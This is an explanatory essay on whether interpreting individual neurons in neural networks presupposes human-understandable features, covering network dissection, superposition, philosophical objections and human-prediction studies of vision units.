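# Does interpreting individual neurons assume that networks learn features humans can understand?

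## Neurons, directions and features

Neuron interpretation studies what one small part of an artificial neural network responds to and what that part contributes to the result. A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the layout of the procedure, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. Because nobody decides what any particular weight is for, a network can work well even when its makers can't explain how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this.

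Single neurons are an obvious place to start interpreting a network, and researchers have reported neurons that respond to curves, dog heads, snow and Python code. Critics object that this approach makes a large assumption, that a network computes with features people would recognise and represents each one in its own neuron.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. For the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive, so the neuron's output,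 called its activation, is about 0.67. For the same inputs, a neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero. Researchers say that the first neuron "fires" on this input and the second does not.

Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

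Networks for images usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The result is a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever a particular pattern appears. Some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position within it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses it for a single position, though most of its pictures are for whole channels. The word "unit" covers both, since it means any single built-in part of a network that outputs a number or a map of numbers. Much of the early evidence about units comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

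### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that list. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original list plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing of its own, but earlier layers affect later ones through it.

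Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, so the numbers for a word late in a sentence can depend on a word near the start. MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, also known as feed-forward layers, work on each token separately and contain the neurons. An MLP layer expands the stream's numbers into a list that is typically four times as long, applies a nonlinearity to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the stream's original length before adding it to the stream. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one entry in the longer list and counts it as having fired when its value is positive.

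The entries of the residual stream are not called neurons because the individual entries have no special standing. If one rotated the entire stream, and every set of weights that touches it to match, the model would behave identically even though each entry would hold a different number. The entries of an MLP layer do have special standing because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Such axes form a "privileged basis", which gives some reason to expect the properties that the network computes to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they do.

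### Reading along a direction

If a layer has only two neurons, and on some input the first has activation 3 and the second has activation 1, then the layer's activity is the vector (3, 1). This vector is a point on a plane with one axis per neuron. The same description applies to a real layer, except that it has thousands of axes.

Looking at the first neuron means reading this point along the first axis, which gives 3. One can equally well read it along any other line through the origin. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the units in a layer, and to read along it one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds. For the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, where the √2 only keeps the length at 1, the reading is

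(3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/√2 = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83.

Neither neuron shows this quantity alone. The activities (2, 2) and (1, 3) give the same 2.83, even though the first neuron drops from 3 to 2 to 1. If the network represented the presence of a dog along the diagonal, a researcher who watched only the first neuron would see its activity fall by two thirds while the value representing the dog stayed the same. The same pair of neurons can also represent a second quantity along (1, −1)/√2, where the three activities give about 1.41, 0 and −1.41.

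Such readings are more than a change of coordinates, because the network can compute them itself. Every neuron in the next layer begins with a weighted sum, so one with equal weights on both of these neurons computes the diagonal reading (up to scale) in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to represent things as directions, since information stored in a more tangled form would take several layers to recover. It also cites word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". On this picture, when several properties are present at once, a layer's activity is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. This is a well-supported hypothesis about networks,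 and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a claim that could have been false.

A neuron is a special case of a direction, with weight 1 on itself and weight 0 on every other neuron in the layer. So "the network represents dogs along some direction in this layer" is a much weaker claim than "the network represents dogs in this neuron", and it can be true when the claim about the neuron is false. A layer can also represent more properties than it has neurons if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

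### How people interpret a unit

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, select those that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common.

A second method makes the input from scratch. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the image that raise the unit's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain that this separates what causes the unit to fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. Photographs of dogs often contain grass and leads too, whereas everything in the synthesised image is there because it raised the activation.

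Researchers can also match a unit against a list of labelled concepts. In the version Feucht and Bau describe, researchers mark the parts of each image where a channel is in the top 1% of its range. A separate model marks the parts that show a concept, such as an aeroplane or a head, and the researchers measure how much the two areas overlap.

Researchers can also switch a unit off by setting its output to zero and see what the network then gets wrong. In a scene classifier, removing a single unit that seemed to stand for snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

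The newest approach uses a language model to describe neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the description's score measured how closely the predictions matched the actual activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for image networks by feeding the proposed description to an image generator and testing whether the unit fires on the resulting pictures.

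These five methods give different kinds of evidence. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, separates experiments that change the input and measure the neuron's response from experiments that change the neuron and measure the effect on the output. Synthesising an image is the first kind, as is the check by Ji and colleagues. Collecting examples, matching labels and scoring descriptions change neither the input nor the neuron, and only record when the neuron fires. Only switching a neuron off tests its effect on the output.

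### Features and concepts

This work usually produces a word or phrase, such as "snow", "curve" or "legal clauses", which names a human concept and may not match the network's feature exactly. A feature is a property or variable that the network computes with, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a category in a person's head, with whatever boundaries that person gives it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, draw a similar distinction. They describe features as the basic elements of a network's representations and concepts as groupings of things in the world by shared properties, and they say the two need not coincide.

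Even when a model's features are close to human concepts, they can be more or less specific. Feucht and Bau recount a suggestion by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, who searched language models for interpretable neurons. A small model might have one feature for text in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate features for capitals in acronyms, in the constants of a Python program, and in people shouting on the internet. Someone looking for "the capitals neuron" in the larger model has a good concept, but the model may have nothing that matches it.

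Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to define a feature without circularity. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat plus car" qualifies as much as "cat", which misses what seemed special about the examples that first led people to look for features. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude, for instance, a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might use but chemists have never noticed. The third, which they prefer, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

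The second definition has a worse problem for this question, because it would make "networks learn features that humans can understand" true by definition and leave nothing to investigate. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that did much to revive the study of single neurons, avoids this by using two terms. A feature is any single number computed from the input, in practice a direction and often just a neuron. A *meaningful* feature is one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. The essay's claim that most features are meaningful is then a claim about networks that could turn out to be wrong, and the essay defends it with evidence.

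### "This neuron is a dog detector"

Unit 409 in one of the middle layers of InceptionV1 fires for photographs of dogs' heads. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks how anyone could know that it is a dog-head detector. It might respond to snouts but take in a wide area around them, or respond to a kind of fur that grows only on heads. All three kinds of detector would fire for much the same photographs. In this case a synthesised image helped, because it showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged into something like a head.

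By contrast, the first image synthesised for another unit in the same network suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced a more varied set of images for that unit, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be mostly fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to those of fur.

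Even if the label is right, and the unit fires for dogs and for nothing else, the label doesn't show how the network uses the unit's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron in a language model that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences, and a description of when it fires fits both equally well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) split the statement that a neuron represents something into two claims. The first is that the neuron fires on all the relevant inputs and only on those. The second is that the neuron carries the information onward, so that changing its value changes the network's behaviour in the way the label predicts. A neuron could satisfy the first claim perfectly while no later layer used it, and calling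 it a dog detector would then explain nothing about why the network labels a photograph "dog".

People who describe neurons seldom separate these things. Ji and colleagues complain that existing methods all assume each neuron has a well-defined function and contributes usefully to the network's decision, when some neurons may be redundant. What must be true of the network, and of the people looking at it, for "this neuron is a dog detector" to explain anything?

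## The objection, premise by premise

The fullest version of the objection comes from the philosophy of science and starts from models much simpler than neural networks. In Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon, two of the quantities are the masses of the two bodies, and the equation connecting them describes their gravitational attraction. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such a model elementwise representational because every variable, relation and parameter in it represents an element of the phenomenon, meaning the real-world process that the model describes.

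Few models fully meet the definition. Many include a noise term, for example, which absorbs whatever the model leaves out and need not represent anything in particular. An element also doesn't have to mean something by itself, as long as it has a fixed meaning given the rest of the model.

### Why classical models have this property and networks don't

Freiesleben and colleagues work through a small example with data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts a student's maths grade from the same student's grade in Portuguese:

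predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The 10.46 is the predicted maths grade for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55. The 0.77 means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese score about 0.77 points higher in maths on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. A researcher can read a finding about students directly off a number in the model.

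The model has this property because people built it from a few variables they already understood and allowed only simple relations between them. When researchers find a meaningless part in such a model, they usually work out an interpretation for it or remove it.

We can train a three-layer neural network on the same data, using everything known about each student. Its mean squared error on students it has not seen is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the one-variable model and 12.4 for a linear model with all the variables. But the network has three 31-by-31 grids of weights, or 2,883 numbers, and nobody can interpret any of them the way we can interpret the 0.77. Raising one weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the others. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, so it doesn't remove a weight for being meaningless.

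This example is about weights, but a unit is more likely than a weight to mean something. A unit could track how much help a student gets at home even if none of the weights feeding into it meant anything. The case against interpreting units therefore needs a further argument.

### "A hopeless enterprise"

Freiesleben and colleagues consider the reply that the elements of a network may have natural counterparts in the world that only come to light after long scrutiny. They think this reply rests on the intuition that human representations are "near-optimal to perform prediction tasks", so learning algorithms will eventually rediscover them. On this view, a network that has to recognise cars ends up detecting wheels and windows because there is hardly a better way to do it.

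They find this unlikely. Standard training does nothing to give each element its own meaning, and some techniques, such as dropout, work against it. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. In experiments they cite, some units do show a weak association with a human concept, but often the same unit also responds to other things, and other units respond to the same concept. Changing such a unit generally doesn't change the prediction in the way one would expect from the concept. Most of this research is on images, where people can easily see objects as made of parts, so it may make networks seem to think more like humans than they do.

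In an earlier version of the paper, Freiesleben and colleagues concluded that analysing single elements "will therefore be a hopeless enterprise". In the final version, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2024, they write that it "appears to be a hopeless enterprise", at least if the goal is scientific inference.

The verdict applies only to scientific inference, by which they mean learning about the phenomenon, such as how language skills relate to maths skills. For that purpose, they recommend treating the network as a representation of the phenomenon only as a whole. They distinguish inference from auditing, which aims to learn about the model itself, and accept that an auditor may be interested in single elements that correspond to nothing in the world. Most people who interpret neurons are closer to auditors. They want to know why the network called the photograph a dog, and a unit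 could help explain that without revealing anything about dogs. So the verdict, taken strictly, doesn't rule out neuron interpretation. The experiments behind it are a stronger objection, because a unit that doesn't affect the prediction as its label suggests is a poor guide to the network as well.

### Three assumptions and two tests

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a story that he thinks much of the machine-learning community believes. In this story, networks now do things that only people used to do, such as writing fluent text. People use concepts to do these things, so networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them in their units or in some other part, such as a layer.

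Freiesleben finds three assumptions in this story:

1. Networks work well. He accepts this because of their practical success, although the theory that would explain the success is incomplete.
2. Networks learn human concepts. He finds evidence on both sides and thinks it likely that they learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.
3. Single units represent the human concepts that networks learn. He considers the evidence for this very weak.

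To make these claims testable, he has to say what a human concept is. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so he describes what they do. A concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't, and it lets anyone who has learned it perform certain tasks, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Which concepts count as human therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had hunting concepts that nobody now understands.

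Freiesleben then proposes two tests for whether part of a model represents a concept. The first is coactivation: the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second is functional role: removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a unit would represent addition if it were active every time the network added two numbers and the network could no longer solve ordinary sums without it. Freiesleben expects most real cases to pass the tests only approximately. His tests are similar to the two claims that Huang, Geiger and colleagues distinguish about neurons in language models.

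Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use three criteria from earlier work by Harding to judge whether a network's activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. If researchers copy the relevant activity from a picture of a dog into the processing of a picture without one, the network should become more likely to treat the second picture as showing a dog. This check is more specific than removing a unit, which can harm performance for reasons unrelated to the unit's label. The criteria also apply to patterns of activity across any number of units, so a network could meet all three without having a single unit that represents dogs.

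### The four assumptions

"This neuron is a dog detector" can explain why a network called a photograph a dog only if several things are true at once. In general form, they are:

1. Existence: the network computes with distinct features.
2. Access: people can grasp those features.
3. Location: each feature sits in one unit.
4. Role: that unit does the feature's work in the computation.

The objection adds two further premises, that neuron interpretation assumes all four claims and that at least one of them is false. It concludes that labels on neurons don't explain what networks do. Freiesleben's claim that networks learn human concepts combines existence with access, and his claim about single units combines location with role. The four are worth separating because evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

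Even good performance doesn't guarantee existence. A long table of inputs and correct outputs would give the right answer for every case it listed without using any features. Freiesleben began his investigation with a similar doubt, asking whether networks are "just estimators of conditional densities", meaning that they only estimate how likely each answer is for a given input. He finds some reassurance in transfer learning, where engineers reuse layers from a network trained for one task in a network for another. This often works well with little new data, so the layers must hold something more general than the quirks of the first dataset. But it doesn't follow that what they hold divides into distinct items, as existence requires.

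Even if the features exist, people may lack access to them. Freiesleben imagines a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the overall shape, or details such as pleats and shoelaces, which people also notice. It could also use a real and reliable feature that is not a human concept, such as a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that nobody uses to recognise one.

But people may be able to learn a concept they don't yet use. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry content on the other. These high-low frequency detectors seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. The researchers had not expected such a feature and were confused at first, but they found it simple once they understood it. By Freiesleben's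 definition, it became a human concept as soon as one of them could use it and explain it to someone else.

Access fails more seriously if no amount of effort would help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "alien concepts" as concepts that matter to a network's computation but that nobody can translate into human terms. An example would be hard to give, because anyone who could say exactly what the concept was would have shown that it wasn't alien. The sweater texture shows only that networks may use features people don't, which is a much weaker conclusion.

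In InceptionV1, access holds for the car feature but location fails. One layer has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no such unit and that the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. The feature is equally easy to understand in both layers, but only the first has a unit that one could label "car".

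Location can hold without role. For example, a unit might fire only for cats, yet the network might recognise cats just as well after someone removes that unit. Freiesleben cites experiments in which removing units that seemed meaningful had little or no effect on performance.

The assumptions don't have to fail in this order. The high-low frequency detectors had their own units before anyone understood them, so the assumption about location held even though nobody yet had the concept for what they detected.

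Separating the assumptions also weakens Freiesleben and colleagues' diagnosis. If human representations were near-optimal, that would be a reason to expect networks to use features that people understand, but not to expect each feature to have its own unit. A network could recognise cars by their wheels and still spread "wheel" over fifty units. Dropout is a reason to doubt the location assumption, but not the access assumption. Someone could reject near-optimality and still find that many units have clear meanings, or accept it and find that none do.

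Freiesleben and colleagues also don't name anyone who holds the near-optimality belief. Olah and colleagues come closest to holding it when they suggest that similar features form in different networks, and perhaps in brains. But they say their work on circuits, the small groups of connected features that carry out part of a computation, could survive even if this is false. Their stated reason for thinking that neurons are understandable is the thousands of hours they have spent looking at them.

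### Presupposing, betting and testing

The remaining premise is that neuron interpretation takes the four assumptions for granted. A method that "assumes" something may presuppose it, bet on it or test it. Someone who drills for oil bets that there is oil in the ground, because they lose money if there isn't. The drilling also tests the claim, because a dry well is evidence against it. A contract that fixes the price per barrel presupposes that there will be barrels. The objection is most serious if neuron interpretation presupposes the four assumptions in the same way, because then no result it could produce would reveal that they were wrong.

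Philosophers of science have long studied the strategy of splitting a system into functions and assigning each to a part. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies this work to neural networks and treats the strategy as a heuristic for discovery. Assigning a function to a part involves "a genuine commitment" to that function and an obligation to show that something in the system performs it. On this account, a researcher may start with the label "dog detector" as long as the label then has to survive experiments.

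Olah and colleagues call their own claims "deliberately speculative" and compare them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also explain how a claim about a circuit could fail. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights, so a wrong prediction would count against the claim.

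Their work on curve detectors shows how much checking this can involve, and any of the checks could have proved them wrong. They showed the units artificial curves at many angles and found that each unit fired only near its expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. They traced the weights that feed the units and the later units that use their output. Finally, they set the weights by hand based on their understanding of how the network detects curves, and the result behaved much like the original.

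One result did go against the idea of one feature per unit. Olah and colleagues reported that unit 55 in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Freiesleben and colleagues used synthesised images of this same unit to show that units generally don't stand for unique concepts. Since the method produced the example its critics use, it can't be presupposing one feature per unit.

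The answer is different for access, the claim that people can understand the features, because no single failure counts for much against it. Olah and colleagues say that typical neurons, "or in some cases, other directions", are understandable, and that many neurons are mysterious at first. A researcher who accepts this can reasonably respond to a neuron that makes no sense by studying it further or trying another direction in the same layer. Olah and colleagues also say they intend their claims partly as advice about how it is useful to understand networks, and an experiment can't refute advice in the way it can refute a prediction.

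Ayonrinde and Jaburi openly state the assumption about access, which they call Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a suitable class, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The class still needs a precise definition, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that either form is true. They do argue that the field needs at least the weak form, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

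*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly lists the "working assumptions" that many interpretability researchers share: networks encode variables in their activations, later layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits carry out algorithms that people can understand at some level. It calls for work to formalise these assumptions. They include both existence and access, but they don't require a single neuron to encode a feature.

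### Can a search for human concepts find anything else?

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, partly defends the methods researchers use to find concepts in networks, arguing that they provide evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts. For instance, a network trained only to name scenes appears to learn something like "aeroplane" because aeroplanes help it to recognise hangars and airfields. Freiesleben counts Räz among those who find the evidence for concepts in individual units compelling, but Räz's own position is more cautious. He writes that networks also spread concepts over many neurons, and he considers the existing detection methods unreliable.

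One of Räz's reasons supports the critics. Matching a unit against labelled image regions can only find concepts on the list of labels. If a unit responds to something else, the method will return the nearest label or none. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which holds that the best of the explanations people have thought of may still be false, because the true one may not be among them.

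If people inspect the image regions directly, they no longer need the list, but the ambiguity that made the dog-head detector hard to label remains. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Synthesised images have a similar weakness, because a person still has to say what they show. Freiesleben warns that people who expect human concepts will tend to find them in strange and ambiguous pictures, and may miss textures the network relies on.

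Methods that look beyond single units can have the same limitation. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) represents a concept as a direction in the activity of a whole layer. The researcher supplies images that show the concept and others that don't, and a simple classifier finds the direction that best separates the layer's activity for the two groups. The researcher then checks whether moving the activity along that direction changes the network's predictions. As Freiesleben points out, nobody can use this method to look for a non-human concept, because nobody could supply the example images.

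*ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool, continues this kind of work by relating individual neurons to a predefined set of concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats some of a network's concepts as understandable to humans and allows that others may not be. It reports that most interpretability research concentrates on the concepts people readily understand, and that the rest remain underexplored.

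The critics are right that a search limited to human concepts can't show how much of a network people could understand. Finding a thousand such concepts would reveal little about what else the network computes with. But the critics' point gives no reason to doubt any concept that had passed proper tests.

Some methods can also give people concepts they didn't already have. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had set out to look for, by examining what made individual units fire. But this approach still requires that somebody eventually understand what a unit responds to. A unit that nobody can interpret might respond to an alien concept, a mixture of familiar ones or something that a more patient researcher would recognise, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone.

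Räz suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses and counting a concept as found only when several agree. He also suggests training networks on artificial datasets in which the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, already have labels. Both ideas would make individual labels more trustworthy, but they would help less with access in general, because the methods he proposes to combine all depend on a person to supply or recognise the concept.

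Location and role don't have this problem, because researchers can choose a concept they already understand and check whether a unit responds to it and plays its role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben says he would change his mind if he saw a network in which individual units coactivate with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the role that the concepts play in its predictions.

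## Whether a single unit responds to a single human concept

Coactivation is the easier of Freiesleben's two tests, because it only requires observing a unit while the network processes many inputs. Researchers have run versions of it since at least 2013. Most of the results date from before 2025 and concern image classifiers that are small by current standards. The one studied most often is AlexNet, whose success at classifying photographs in 2012 started the modern boom in neural networks.

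### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score, rather than a researcher's visual judgement, to determine what a unit responds to. They started with Broden, a collection of images labelled, usually pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts. The concepts range from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes, and each corresponds to an English word. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

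They then ran every image through the network. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images, and marked the area of each image where it did so. A unit's grid is coarser than the image, so they first stretched it to fit. Finally, they compared the marked area with the labelled area for every concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

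IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of the areas

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the one with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label.

That cut-off is low, since two areas of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8. But the 0.5% rule also holds scores down. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels. A unit whose marked area fell entirely on the concept would still score only 0.5/5 = 0.1, and a unit with no relation to the concept would score about 0.005. A unit that scored 0.04 would have about 42% of its marked area on the concept, far more than the 5% expected by chance, but more than half of its strongest activity would still fall elsewhere.

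Bau and colleagues also asked online workers to look at patches from 15 images that strongly activated a unit and judge whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the workers accepted an earlier, human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194 units, they accepted the label from network dissection 71% of the time, while a second group of workers accepted the human description 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden includes few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect.

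Some units score poorly because the vocabulary has no single label for what they respond to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, a 2020 paper, allowed labels that join several words with "or". The best single label for one unit was "indoor greenhouse", with an IoU of 0.098. Adding "greenhouse" and "vegetable garden" raised it to 0.130, and a person would recognise the three together as one kind of place. For other units, the longer labels combined things that seem unrelated, such as mountains with highways, or dining rooms with fire escapes. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to one.

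### Rotating the axes

Four years before network dissection, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that individual units are special in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with the images whose activations were largest along a random direction in the same layer. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit responded most to digits with a rounded lower stroke, and a random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The results for AlexNet were similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units. They judged the images by eye and reported no counts.

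Bau and colleagues tested the same claim numerically. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the axes at random, which replaces every unit with a mixture of all 256. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can classify images just as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one axis fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if concepts lay along most directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

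This result is good evidence that training aligned some concepts with individual units. It also fits the account of privileged bases, since AlexNet applies its nonlinearity to each unit separately. But the test compared the units only with random directions, so a well-chosen set of directions might match concepts better than the units do. The test also doesn't show a one-to-one match, because several units in a layer can match the same concept and one unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts.

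The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the top images had something in common, and found that they did along almost any direction. That test is evidently too easy, since Bau and colleagues found that the active regions seldom matched a word on a list when they tested random directions.

How well units line up with concepts also depends on details of training that have little to do with accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues expected dropout to make meaningful units less likely, but when Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, they found fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch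 normalisation makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. If they are right, two equally good networks could use much the same features, but people might be able to find those features by looking at units in only one of them.

### Cats, cars and butterflies

A unit that responds to two kinds of thing may still respond to a single concept. Bau and colleagues found one unit that fires for horses and dogs, and another that fires for jets and white ellipsoids. "Four-legged animal" and "smooth white oblong" would describe these fairly well. Unit 55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, is the standard example of a unit that is hard to describe this way. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* notes that nobody has found anything cats and cars share that would explain the unit's responses.

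Researchers can test whether the images that most activate a unit belong together without relying on human judgments of similarity. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) groups the images by the activity of the whole layer. One unit responded to apples, sports and net-like patterns. Its images fell into separate clusters, and the directions computed from those clusters responded to the different kinds of image more cleanly than the unit did. Another unit responded to elliptical shapes of many kinds, and its images formed a single cluster. Language models also have units that respond to several patterns. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

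Even a unit with only one apparent subject may be a poor detector of it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the 60 most strongly activating photographs show monarch butterflies. Those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs they had, and 72 of the others produce zero activation. Lowering the activation threshold includes more monarchs but also other things. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it show something else.

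The last figure exaggerates the unit's weakness because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch, so even a modest fraction of the others will outnumber the monarchs. At the same threshold, the proportion of monarch photographs that pass is 82 percentage points higher than the proportion of other photographs. The unit carries a lot of information about monarchs, but it is not enough on its own to identify them.

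Gale and colleagues then tested network dissection on the highest-scoring "bus" unit from each of three networks. Buses made up 0%, 27% and 53% of the photographs that activated these units most. On average, all three units responded more to buses than to other things, and in one network the difference was tenfold. These figures may slightly understate the units' selectivity, because each photograph has only one official label and a picture labelled as something else may contain a bus. Even so, calling these units "bus detectors" greatly overstates how selective they are.

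### What people can predict about a unit

A label may fail because the unit has no simple pattern or because the pattern has no name. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested units without naming their patterns. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

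When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. Synthesised images helped them less in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tried them. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the newest designs were slightly harder. The results show no sign that larger networks have enough units for each feature to have its own, which the researchers had thought possible.

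The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph was among the strongest activators in all of ImageNet and the other among the weakest. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and people given synthesised examples did little better than guess. They had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it ordinarily behaves.

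A high score doesn't show that a unit responds to a single concept. Someone who saw cats and cars among the examples for unit 55 could correctly choose a new picture of a car. Zimmermann and colleagues openly assume that features line up with units. They take the better-than-chance scores as a sign that this approach is not entirely misguided, but accept that features could still be represented in other ways.

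Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used those human judgments to compare units with other directions. Their index uses a separate image-comparison model to measure how similar a unit's five most activating images are. They tested whether this model was a fair substitute for people by running it on the same two-photograph test. Its agreement with the participants reached 0.71 in the early layers of one network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was weaker in later layers.

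They then looked for directions in an early layer with K-means, an algorithm that sorts images into groups by the activity they produce. The 256 directions it found scored higher than the layer's 256 units. Even the better half of the units improved when K-means recombined them. The advantage was largest when similarity was defined by colour and smallest when it was defined by category, so it is the weakest evidence about the concepts people usually look for. K-means is also favoured by the test, because it groups images by similar activity and the index gives higher scores to groups of images that look alike.

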